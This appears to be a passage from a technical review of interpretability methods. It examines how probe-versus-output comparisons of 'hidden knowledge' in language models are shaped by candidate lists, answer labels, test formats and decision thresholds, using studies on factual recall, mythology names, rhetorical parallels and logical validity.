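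Randomly chosen wrong answers are mostly easy to rule out. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses two kinds of list to separate this effect from knowledge of the fact. Each fact comes with four wrong candidates, all real entities of the right type. In the random setting, a model can often pick the correct answer using shallow cues, such as whether a name fits the culture the question is about. In the hard setting, the wrong candidates come from the same semantic and cultural neighbourhood as the correct one, so these cues help much less and a high score is better evidence that the model knows the fact.

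The number of candidates is a poor guide to difficulty. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tests models that match images with captions. Ten wrong images selected by search lowered the models' accuracy as much as 130 to 230 random ones. For captions, ten selected by search had the same effect as 150 to 740 random ones. The study also gave the models two tests on the same queries. The first required scoring the right item above a few handcrafted wrong ones, and the second required finding a right item in a large collection. Passing the first test did not predict success on the second for any model, but each model failed the first on only 14 to 35 queries, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

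Both examples concern one side of the comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how the list of candidate answers can change the ranking of two selection methods. A model wrote four answers to each reasoning problem. One method picked an answer using a probe on the model's hidden states, and the other used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line. In the first set, some answers never reached a readable conclusion. For the second set, the researcher resampled until all four answers had one.

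| Set of answers | Questions | Probe correct | Surface features correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sampled | 39 | 34 | 35 | 23.0 |
| All four readable | 32 | 27 | 24 | 20.7 |

Unfinished answers are easy to reject from their form alone. Without them in the list, the surface method's success rate fell from 90 to 75 per cent, while the probe's fell only from 87 to 84. The probe went from slightly behind to nine points ahead. With 32 questions, that lead could still be due to chance (95 per cent interval −6 to +25 points).

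Villuri and colleagues built wrong answers that can't be recognised without seeing the question. In their task, an ant walks on a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. They made the wrong answers by shuffling the true endpoints among the walks so that no walk kept its own. Every wrong answer is therefore the right answer to another question, and a classifier that saw only the proposed endpoint scored 0.500, which is chance. On long walks, which the model could not track without writing out its steps, the logit margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which the researchers interpreted as showing no hidden knowledge. On short walks, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

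This method works well when any answer could plausibly fit any question. It works less well for names, because the spouse of a Roman emperor is easy to rule out as the answer to a question about a film star. For names, a researcher has to find plausible wrong answers, and the simplest source is the model itself.

### Wrong answers sampled from the model

Sampling from the tested model supplies strong wrong answers like "BMW", which a random list of companies would probably omit. But it also selects answers by P(a|q), one of the scores under test, because P(a|q) is the chance that the model generates answer a in a single draw. Unless the list is very long, its wrong answers are mainly those with the highest P(a|q).

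A correct answer that the researchers add by hand has been selected in the opposite way, because it is on the list only after the model failed to produce it. How low its probability must be depends on the number of draws. If the model generates an answer with probability p, the chance that it never appears in N draws is (1 − p)^N:

| Probability of the answer | Never in 8 draws | Never in 200 | Never in 1,000 |
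|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | ≈0 | ≈0 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Calderon and colleagues drew eight samples per question and warn that a correct answer with a probability of about 0.1 or less often appears in none of them. But a correct answer that is missing from 1,000 samples almost certainly has a probability well below 0.01, so it will nearly always have a lower P(a|q) than the model's most probable wrong answers.

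The list is therefore biased against P(a|q). It is certain to include the wrong answers that P(a|q) overrates but may omit those that only the probe overrates, and the probe's K might be lower if they were included. This bias affects the published 40 per cent gap less directly, because that gap compares the probe with P(True), which doesn't determine which answers get sampled. But P(True) and P(a|q) come from the same output layer, and a model may well give high P(True) scores to the wrong answers it tends to produce. That would also make the list harder for P(True) than for a probe that makes different mistakes.

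The method can reasonably be defended because the wrong answers a model tends to give are the ones that matter in use, and a score that can't reject them is of little help. But K is defined over all plausible wrong answers, and on such a list it measures only how well a score corrects the model's own errors.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, removed the probability bias by matching. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. In English, among answers of at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The hint contains information, so the correction alone doesn't prove that the model knew the fact. They therefore compared correct first tokens that were not among the model's own top candidates with wrong first tokens of the same answer type and prior probability. The models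 continued more confidently from the correct tokens. P(a|q) could not have separated the two groups by their first tokens, because the matching had made those tokens equally probable.

Confidence in the continuation is an expressed score because it comes from token probabilities. These probabilities therefore show, without a probe, some of the knowledge that is missing when models answer freely. But the models could seldom use that knowledge. When the researchers searched over possible first characters without knowing the correct answer, accuracy rose little because the models scored their own wrong start higher.

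The number of draws also limits comparisons between models. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3 32B, a larger model than Llama, Gekhman and colleagues found an average relative gap in K of 12.5 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Llama. To save computing power, they drew only 200 answers per question for Qwen, instead of 1,000. An answer with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 82 per cent of 200-answer lists, compared with 37 per cent of 1,000-answer lists. The difference of 1.5 points is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

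### With and without the added answer

Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of adding the reference answer to the sampled answers by computing K* with and without it. In the version without it, they set K* to 0 when no sampled answer was correct.

Adding the answer did not raise K* for P(a|q) in any of the 12 setups, and lowered it in seven. To raise K*, the added answer would have to outrank every wrong answer, even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Adding it can easily lower K*, because a question that the score had ranked perfectly now has an extra correct answer near the bottom. For the probe, K* rose considerably in all 12 setups. K, unlike K*, also rose for P(a|q). In 97 per cent of the questions where it did, the model had sampled no correct answer, so K started at 0 and outranking even one wrong answer was enough to raise it.

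The probe's result is hard to explain as the probe simply scoring likely answers higher, because it would then have ranked the added answers near the bottom, as P(a|q) did. The probe may still have used other clues, such as the style of a name.

Gekhman and colleagues give two figures for how often the probe ranks an answer first that the model never generates. The introduction says 9 per cent of questions, and the results section says 7.2. The 9 per cent counts questions in which the probe scores the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never generated it. The 7.2 per cent has three conditions:

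- None of the 1,000 samples was correct, in any wording.
- The reference answer has a P(a|q) below 0.01.
- The probe's K* is 1.

The Volvo question fits the description of the 9 per cent but not that of the 7.2 per cent, because the model did sample "Volvo". Such questions could account for the difference. The samples lacked the reference wording in 64 per cent of questions but lacked any correct answer in only 56 per cent, so in about 8 per cent the model found another correct wording. The probability condition should exclude very little, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only a 0.004 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. It could exclude more if P(a|q) leaves out the token that ends an answer, because the probability of a short name would then include that of every longer name that begins with it.

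Either figure covers a minority of the questions that the model never answered correctly. Dividing 7.2 by 56 gives about 13 per cent, so the probe failed this test on the other 87 per cent. Guessing would do much worse than the probe on long lists. The spouse questions had over 200 different candidates on average, so a guess would be right less than once in a hundred tries on a typical list. On a list as short as the Volvo one, guessing would put "Volvo Buses" first one time in six.

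Adding the answer also changes how useful the probe appears. Gekhman and colleagues let each method choose one answer per question and averaged the accuracy over the three models:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Highest P(a\|q) among the samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

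When the model supplies all the candidate answers, the probe gains 2.5 points over greedy decoding. Adding the correct answer to the list gains another 8.3 points, but the researchers stress that this gain is unavailable in practice, since someone must already know the answer to add it. Gemma has the largest relative gap in K but gained only 3.9 points from the added answer, while Mistral gained 11.9. K is high when correct answers outscore wrong ones in most pairs, but a single wrong answer with the top score is enough to get the question wrong.

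### One-sided lists and wrong labels

K can only be computed when a question has at least one correct and one wrong candidate. In 56 per cent of questions, no sampled answer is correct. Setting K to 0 for these questions gives the internal and expressed sides the same score, which shrinks the absolute gap. If the probe gets 0.85 and the best expressed score gets 0.65 on the remaining 44 per cent, their averages over all the questions are 0.374 and 0.286. The absolute gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09, while the relative gap stays at 31 per cent because both averages shrink in proportion. In the main results, the reference answer is added to the candidates, so K is computed for these questions instead of being set to 0.

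At the other extreme, the study dropped easy questions for which every sampled answer was correct. With fewer draws per question, a model is less likely to produce a wrong answer, so a study would drop more of these questions and keep a harder set.

A few lists had unusually many correct answers because the model added remarks to the name, as in "Helen. This answer relates to the Greek mythology context," and each version counted as a separate candidate. Gekhman and colleagues kept these versions after checking that their findings did not depend on them.

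Labels determine which pairs exist, so a wrong label changes the list as much as a missing answer does. In the Volvo question, exact string matching would accept "Volvo Buses" and mark "Volvo" as wrong. The language-model judge sometimes makes the opposite mistake and accepts a wrong answer. The table shows both cases, with "BMW" as the wrong answer that the judge might have accepted:

| Labels | Pairs | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe | Gap to best expressed score |
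|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| "Volvo" marked wrong | 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "BMW" marked correct | 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Both errors narrow the gap between the probe and the best expressed score, but they affect P(a|q) in opposite ways. Exact matching removes the only correct answer that the model would ever produce, so the K of P(a|q) falls to 0 and the gap between P(a|q) and the probe grows from 0.625 to 1. Accepting "BMW" raises the K of P(a|q), because "BMW" is the model's most probable wrong answer, and lowers the probe's K, because the probe rejects it. The probe's K* also falls from 1 to 0. A study that relied on exact matching could therefore exaggerate hidden knowledge if answer probability were its only expressed score, and understate it if it also used P(True).

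## Classifying against naming: mythological figures in 18 models

Unlike Inside-Out, some studies give the probe answers to judge but have the model write its own. Li and colleagues did this in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), using the open model LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. They trained each probe to tell true answers from false ones using the output of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that together produce each attention update. The best probe judged 83.3 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the model wrote its own answers, 31.6 per cent were true.

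The probe made a yes-or-no decision about a finished answer, while the model had to avoid a misconception that the question invites. Free answers also have no clear guessing level, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, so a model that declined every question would score 100 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore also reported a combined score for truth and informativeness, which was 30.5 per cent. They put the gap between probe and generation at 40 per cent, although 83.3 minus 31.6 is 51.7 points. In their online summary of *Inference-Time Intervention*, they compare 83 per cent with 30 per cent.

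The information the probes found can affect the model's answers. While the model was writing, Li and colleagues shifted the activations of a limited number of attention heads in the direction that separates true answers from false ones. This raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent in Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of the gain may come from more cautious answers, since Li and colleagues also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

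### From name to culture, and from culture to name

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, by Iaroslav Chelombitko, Ekaterina Chelombitko and Mika Hämäläinen, makes a similar comparison and adds a control for answer format. The researchers took 27 roles, such as the god of war and the divine smith, from the folklorist Stith Thompson's index of recurring story elements. For each role, they looked up the figure who fills it in each of ten traditions. The smith is Hephaestus in Greek mythology, Ilmarinen in Finnish and Ptah in Egyptian. They tested the resulting 270 combinations of role and culture on 18 open models with between 1.2 and 34 billion parameters.

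For the internal score, the researchers gave each model a sentence stating that a named figure embodies a certain role, without mentioning the figure's culture. They averaged the hidden activations over the tokens of the name and trained a linear probe at each layer to pick the culture from the ten. At its best layer, the probe scored 0.79 on average.

For the expressed score, they gave the model the culture and the role and asked for the name in five wordings. They accepted an answer if it contained the expected name or nearly matched its spelling, and counted a combination as correct if at least three of the five answers passed. The average was 0.26, which makes the raw gap 0.53.

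The two tasks run in opposite directions, and only the probe chooses from a list. Someone who has read a little about Finland might recognise Ilmarinen as a Finnish name but be unable to name the Finnish smith god.

### The same test with ten options

The researchers suspected that the format explained part of the gap, so they made each question multiple choice. The ten options were the figures who fill the same role in the ten traditions, so the chance level was 0.10 for the model, as it was for the probe. They took the model's choice from its first-token probabilities for the options and combined the results over five wordings and three option orders.

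| Model | Probe | Ten options | Free naming | Probe minus ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 | +0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 | +0.14 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.42 | −0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 | −0.26 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
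| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Mean of all 18 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 | +0.12 |

The average gap falls from 0.53 to 0.12, or to 0.09 without Llama 3.2 1B, whose expressed score of 0.20 the researchers attribute to a failure to follow the answer format. The expressed score is higher than the probe's in five models and equal to it in Phi-4 and Yi 1.5 34B. Inside-Out requires the internal score to beat the best expressed one, so by its test these seven models show no hidden knowledge of which culture a figure belongs to.

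The negative gaps also show that a probe can miss knowledge that the model can express. Each probe had only about 216 training examples, and for most models its accuracy was still rising slightly with all of them in use. For Gemma 4 26B, the best probe, on the third layer, scored 0.69, while the model chose the right name 96 per cent of the time.

Guessing explains little of the rise from 0.26 to 0.67. The ten-option score is 0.63 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tests models on who wrote academic papers, corrects its four-option scores for guessing too. It also measures how often a model picks the right authors from a list after failing to name them. That measure would be at least 55 per cent for the mythology averages, because the models on average fail to name 74 of every 100 figures and pick the right option for at least 41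 of those 74.

### Suppressed or never learned

The researchers treat the three averages as stages of a chain: 0.79 in the hidden states, 0.67 when the model selects a name and 0.26 when it writes one. They conclude that the models know the names but suppress them as they generate text. However, 41 points of the 53-point drop fall between selecting and writing, which are both expressed scores. That part of the gap shows that the models are better at selecting names than writing them, and it doesn't involve the hidden states.

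The ten-option test also doesn't check whether the model knows a figure's role, which free naming requires. Every option fills the same role, so the model can look for the name that sounds Finnish. The probe doesn't need the role either. A model could therefore score perfectly on both without having learned that Ilmarinen is the smith, and then fail to name him because it lacks that knowledge. A list of ten Finnish figures would test whether the model knows the role, since it would have to tell Ilmarinen from Ukko, the thunder god.

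Even if a model has learned the role, recognising a name is usually easier than recalling it. Psychologists have long distinguished the two in people, as Davidson and colleagues note, and some theories attribute them to partly different mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues expect the difference to be larger in language models, because verifying an answer usually means choosing between a few tokens, while writing one means producing a whole sequence, any step of which can go wrong.

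Studies that don't use a probe find the same difference. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered questions about the news more accurately with answer options than without. The difference averaged 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model by this measure, and 21 for GPT-4o mini, the weakest.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares models before and after pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting some of its weights. Pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 90.0 to 86.8 per cent. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the model lost about 0.05 of its 65-point margin over guessing. On the same scale, the average loss was 0.21 when the model wrote an answer without seeing the candidates and 0.10 when it wrote one after seeing them. The difference persisted when the wrong options were spelled much like the right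 one. Weakened memory is a natural explanation, since it would hurt recall first, and it doesn't require any process that stops the model from writing a name it has already recalled.

Some evidence supports the researchers' view that information is lost when a model writes its answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave a model a list of 15 words and had it either write out the acceptable ones or label every word. Both versions showed the model the whole list, so it didn't have to recall anything, but Qwen2.5 72B still scored 0.48 when it wrote the set and 0.71 when it labelled the words. However, a model writing a set can leave words out, which matters less when the answer is one name.

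In the mythology study, the language of the question also mattered. The average rose from 0.26 to 0.34 when a combination counted as known if most answers were correct in either English or a language of the culture. Extra English questions didn't raise it as much, so the models store some names that they fail to give in English. But the 0.34 requires only one language to succeed, and a user who got a different name in each wouldn't know which to believe.

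An internal score comparable to free naming would have to find the name in the activations after the model has read the question. The researchers came close to this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, converting a hidden state into logits, to an earlier layer. It shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In all 18 models, the first token of the expected name did not become the top choice for 5 per cent of the combinations until the last 12 per cent of the layers. Most models did not reach 25 per cent at any layer. The method therefore found no layer at which most of the names were available but later lost. It may underestimate what the earlier layers contain, because they are not trained to feed directly into the final step.

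The researchers also swapped hidden states between prompts about different cultures, which changed which of two names the model preferred, most strongly in the last quarter of the layers. Preferring one of two given names is another form of recognition, so this result doesn't show that the model could have recalled either one.

The wrong answers don't look like suppression by better-known names either. The paper's abstract describes models replacing names from less represented cultures with names from dominant ones. A model that kept replacing Ilmarinen with Hephaestus would give the same wrong answer each time. But when all five answers to a question were wrong, they began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time.

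### Questions with more than one right answer

The answer key makes free naming harder for reasons unrelated to memory. For the Norse magic weapon it lists Gram, the sword of the hero Sigurd, so a model that answers with Thor's hammer Mjölnir gets no credit. For the Greek sun god it lists Apollo and puts Helios under a separate role, the origin of the sun. With ten options, a model can still pick Gram and Apollo, because the options include no other Norse weapon or Greek god.

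Some expected answers don't fit their questions. The answer key describes one role as the thunder god's weapon, but gives Zeus as the Greek answer and Vajra, which is a weapon, as the Indian one. Elsewhere the paper calls the same role the supreme sky god, which fits Zeus but not Vajra. Whichever description the models saw, at least one expected answer was wrong. For the theft of fire in Egyptian mythology, the key has "Prometheus-equivalent", and a footnote explains that no such Egyptian story exists. The researchers excluded four other entries from the scoring for that reason, but not this one.

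The models did best on roles that popular reference works link to a single figure. They almost never named Ceyx, the expected answer for a man who turns into a bird, but several other characters in Greek mythology also become birds. The scores don't distinguish models that lacked information about Ceyx from models that favored another character.

### Two mismatches that remain

The ten-option test gives both sides ten choices, but they still answer different questions. The probe picks a culture for a given name, and the model picks a name for a given culture. Suppose that a model associates two names with two cultures as follows (the numbers are invented):

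| Name | Greek | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ukko | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the task is to pick a culture for each name, the answer is Greek for both Zeus and Ukko, and the accuracy is 0.5. If the task is to pick a name for each culture, the answers are Zeus for Greek and Ukko for Finnish, and the accuracy is 1. The same associations give different accuracies because a general preference for Greek affects only the first task. This effect could partly explain the negative gaps in the Gemma and Qwen models. The researchers could have removed the mismatch by giving the models the same task as the probe, which is to choose which of the ten cultures a name such as Ukko comes from.

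Five figures, among them Apollo and Orpheus, have the same name in the Greek and Roman lists. The probe can't get both versions right, because the same name has two different labels. The ten-option questions for these roles would contain the same name twice unless the researchers merged the duplicates. They report that 49 per cent of the models' errors on Roman figures were the Greek figure in the same role, and interpret this as a pull towards the dominant culture. In some of these errors, the model may have chosen the right name under the wrong letter.

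The other mismatch is that the probe can get much of its score from spelling. The researchers trained a classifier on short letter sequences from the names, without any language model, and it picked the right culture with an accuracy of 0.60 just by learning what Finnish or Japanese names, for example, look like. The probes beat this by 0.19 on average, but the one for Gemma 4 E2B beat it by at most 0.02, which could be chance. Spelling also helps a model choose among the ten options, but it doesn't help a model write a name it can't recall.

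Spelling also affects the study's main evidence for suppression. The researchers call a combination suppressed if the probe finds the right culture but the model writes the wrong name, and on average 65 per cent of combinations are suppressed in this sense. If the spelling classifier replaced the probe and were equally accurate on names that the models could and couldn't write, 0.60 × 0.74, or 44 per cent of all combinations, would count as suppressed, although the classifier contains no knowledge of mythology that a model could suppress.

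Repeated names may have raised both the probe's score and the spelling classifier's. Loki fills three Norse roles and Väinämöinen three Finnish ones, and almost 50 of the 270 entries share their name with another entry from the same culture. The name comes first in the probe's sentence, and a transformer processes text from left to right, so the activations at the name are the same whatever role follows. Unless the researchers kept all copies of a name in the same part of the data, some of the probe's test examples also appeared in its training data.

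### Analogies: 0.93 against 0.18

Even when both sides get a list of candidates, the comparison may still be unfair if the lists differ or one side has an extra clue. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise parallel phrases in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo. Given one phrase, the model or a probe ranked other phrases from the same sermon by how closely they mirrored it.

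Their main measure was mean average precision (MAP). For each correct candidate in a ranking, they calculate what share of the candidates down to that point are correct, then average these shares. If there is only one correct candidate, the result is 1 divided by its rank. A probe on Llama 3.2 1B reached a MAP of 0.93, while the instruction-tuned version got 0.18 when asked to score the candidates itself. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but can't access it when it follows instructions.

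The prompted model had 20 candidates to score. If one of them is correct and the order is random, the expected MAP is:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) / 20 = 0.18

The prompted model was therefore guessing. It also ranked only 47 per cent of pairs correctly, which is about chance. The 8-billion-parameter version did no better. The prompt asked for 20 numerical scores in a fixed format, with reasons for the top three, and a small model may fail at that even if it understands rhetoric.

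The probe also had information about position that the prompt withheld. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and ranking the candidates by their distance from the given phrase, without any language model, gives a MAP of 0.98. The hidden activations came from a run over the whole sermon, so they could reflect which phrases were neighbours, whereas the researchers shuffled the candidates in the prompt to remove clues about position. The similarity between two phrases' activations gave 0.89 even without training. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.90 and 0.91 from the shuffled lists, so the text alone is enough to solve the task, but this doesn't show that Llama's activations contain what those models used.

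In a second task, with short stories that illustrate proverbs, the probe and the prompted Llama models both scored about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues take this to mean that the information is weakly encoded and weakly accessible. But the prompted models ranked only 45 to 49 per cent of pairs correctly, so their 0.35 is again no better than guessing. The probe's chance level is unknown because the paper gives only the letters X and Y for the numbers of correct and incorrect stories per list, so the match between the two scores may mean little.

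### Base models as a measure of format difficulty

The failures of the small Llama models leave open how much of a gap comes from the test format. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, estimated this by also testing base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, with the sentences in each pair differing in one grammatical ending. One score is based on whether the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The other comes from asking the model which sentence is correct, with 1 or 2 as the only permitted answers. Both are expressed scores, with the same items and a chance level of 50 per cent.

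Chen and Jumelet call the difference between the two in trained chat models the inarticulate gap, because they take it to be grammatical knowledge that the models can't put into words. Base models also show a gap, which Chen and Jumelet treat as a baseline for the mismatch in format. For Gemma 3 in the seven languages with the most text online, the base models' gap falls from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. The instruction-trained models' gap is smaller at both sizes (0.228 and 0.038).

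The accuracies for the largest model of each family, averaged over all languages, give the following gaps:

| Model | Base model's gap (points) | Trained model's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.2 | −6.2 |

The trained model's gap is never more than half a point above the baseline in any family. If the baseline measures only unfamiliarity with the question format, subtracting it leaves almost nothing that would count as inarticulate knowledge. Chen and Jumelet instead suggest that the inability to express grammatical knowledge arises before instruction training, because they found that languages with a large gap in the base model also tend to have a large one after training (a correlation of 0.60). On that view, subtracting the baseline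 would remove part of what they want to measure. Their data fit both readings, because a base model's poor answers could come from the format or from a real failure to access what it knows.

Format also affects the probability score. Chen and Jumelet scored the base models on plain sentences but put the same sentences inside a chat template for the trained models. Gemma 4's gap turned negative mainly because its probability score fell by 9.5 points after training, while its accuracy on the explicit question fell by 2.1 points.

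## Ranking against deciding: a model that always answers yes

A yes-or-no question gives the probe and the model the same task, candidates and chance level, which removes the mismatches of the mythology study. The gap between their scores can still be large if the model's cut-off is badly placed. Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case, a model that answers YES to everything, and measured how much of its gap remains with a usable cut-off for its output scores.

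### 1,200 conclusions and one answer

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, received a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and had to answer in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion follows. The 600 arguments use 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each argument appears once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differs by a single edit. Most edits reverse a statement, but a few swap two parts of a sentence. For example, if the premises imply that an application builds and a module passes its tests, the invalid conclusion is that the module builds and the application passes its tests.

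The model answered YES all 1,200 times. It also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions, which the researchers generated with fixed rules instead of a language model. Changing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference. When the researchers asked instead whether the conclusion fails to follow, the model answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were wrong because the conclusions were invalid.

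The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, and selected layer 18 each time. The probe's AUC was 0.964. Some of that comes from the conclusions themselves, since a probe given no premises reached 0.817. The model's answers did not use this information either.

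### The margin behind the answer

The logit margin, which gives a YES when it is above 0, is a linear function of the final hidden state h:

margin = u · h

Here u is the row for YES in the model's output matrix minus the row for NO. The margin therefore has the same form as a probe, but its weights come from the model instead of being fitted to the task.

In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin was above 0 for all 1,200 conclusions, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. But it tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887 (95 per cent interval 0.864 to 0.912).

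The published figures imply an average margin of roughly 3.3 for valid conclusions and 2.5 for invalid ones. Counting only the two permitted words, the probability of YES is about 0.97 for the valid conclusions and 0.92 for the invalid ones. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts all the conclusions in both groups, while a cut-off near 0.95 separates most valid conclusions from most invalid ones.

Psychologists have long distinguished how well an observer can tell two cases apart (sensitivity) from where the observer draws the line between them (the criterion). Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as d′, the distance between the averages of the two groups divided by the standard deviation within a group. For Qwen3-0.6B's margin, d′ is 1.72. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, d′ determines both the AUC and the best accuracy that any cut-off can reach:

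AUC = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.22) = 0.89

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.86) = 0.81

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Both results match the measured values, 0.887 and 0.810, so these two numbers describe the same overlap on different scales.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether a model's sampling temperature changes only the criterion, as changing the rewards does for people. He scored the answers of three models by their length-normalised probability. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 and reduced accuracy, in one case from 59.2 to 33.6 per cent. A model writes different answers at a higher temperature, so the AUCs at two temperatures describe different sets of candidates. Villuri and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the candidates in advance.

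### Three comparisons on the same trials

The results for Qwen3-0.6B can give a large gap or a small one:

| Comparison | Probe | Model's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC against accuracy of the answers | 0.964 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
| AUC against AUC of the margin | 0.964 | 0.887 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy against accuracy, both with fitted cut-offs | 0.898 | 0.810 | 0.088 |

The probe's cut-off counts as fitted because logistic regression learns a constant term along with its weights. With the same measure and a reasonable cut-off for both scores, less than a fifth of the original gap between them remains.

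Using the same measure would not be enough. A researcher could turn the answers into an AUC by scoring every YES as 1 and every NO as 0. With ties counted as half a win, this AUC equals accuracy on a balanced test, so it is 0.500 here and the gap stays at 0.464. The probe would still give each conclusion a graded score, while the model's answers would be scored only 0 or 1.

Comparing a probe's AUC with a model's accuracy also inflates the gap in models with a well-placed cut-off. Qwen3-4B, a larger model of the same family, answers 93.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Its probe has an AUC of 0.989, which is 5.7 points higher, but an accuracy of 95.0 per cent, which is only 1.8 points higher.

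### Three faults and the test that separates them

If a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by measuring the AUC of the margin and of the probe:

| Cause | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Changing one number |
| Output reads the wrong direction | Near 0.5 | High | Using the activations |
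| Knowledge absent | Low | About equally low | Nothing |

The test works because information about the truth can't increase from the final hidden state to the margin to the answer. If the margin ranks conclusions well, it must have contained the information, and the threshold removed it. If the margin ranks them at chance, either the information never existed or valid and invalid conclusions do not differ along u. Only a score computed from the activations can distinguish these two cases.

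The argument holds strictly only for the final hidden state at the position that produces the answer. The probe for Qwen3-0.6B reads layer 18 at the answer word, one position later, so it could in principle use information that the margin could not reflect. A low probe AUC is also weaker evidence than a high one, because it shows only that a linear classifier did not find the information.

By this test, Qwen3-0.6B's error is mainly in its threshold, with a small error in its direction. Its d′ is 2.28 along the best probe direction and 1.72 along u. For Qwen3-4B, d′ is 3.74 along both directions.

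*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* attributes the gaps it finds to the model using the wrong direction in its activations. The researchers trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, and found that in late layers the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. On four-option TruthfulQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option 56.7 per cent of the time, while the first probe identified it 76.3 per cent of the time.

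A wrong threshold could also explain some of their evidence. In their tests on social stereotypes, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions, but Llama chose it in only 13 to 27 per cent of cases and the probe in 38 to 51 per cent. Adding a constant to the score of "undetermined" would also make Llama choose it more often. The researchers compared their method with two others that intervene while the model runs, but not with this kind of correction, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from direction.

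### The same models under 90 prompts

If the threshold explains the answers, accuracy should change whenever a different prompt moves the margins. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations. Of these, 90 used labels with a meaning, such as YES and NO. They measured each combination's offset from 0 as the average margin divided by its standard deviation, ignoring the sign.

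Accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93 over the 90 combinations. Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance even for models whose margins ranked the conclusions well. The same model could answer YES to everything under one wording and NO to everything under another.

Results within each model are more informative than a correlation across five models, which could arise because weaker models have both larger offsets and worse rankings. The margin's AUC varied two to eight times less between prompts than accuracy did. For Phi-3.5-mini, it stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 while accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. Correcting the threshold for each prompt cut the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022. The ranking was less stable in SmolLM2 1.7B, where the margin's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across prompts.

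Training for helpful conversation does not seem to cause the offset. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has had no such training, has an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above 0 and also answers YES to nearly everything. The base version of Qwen3-4B has almost no offset.

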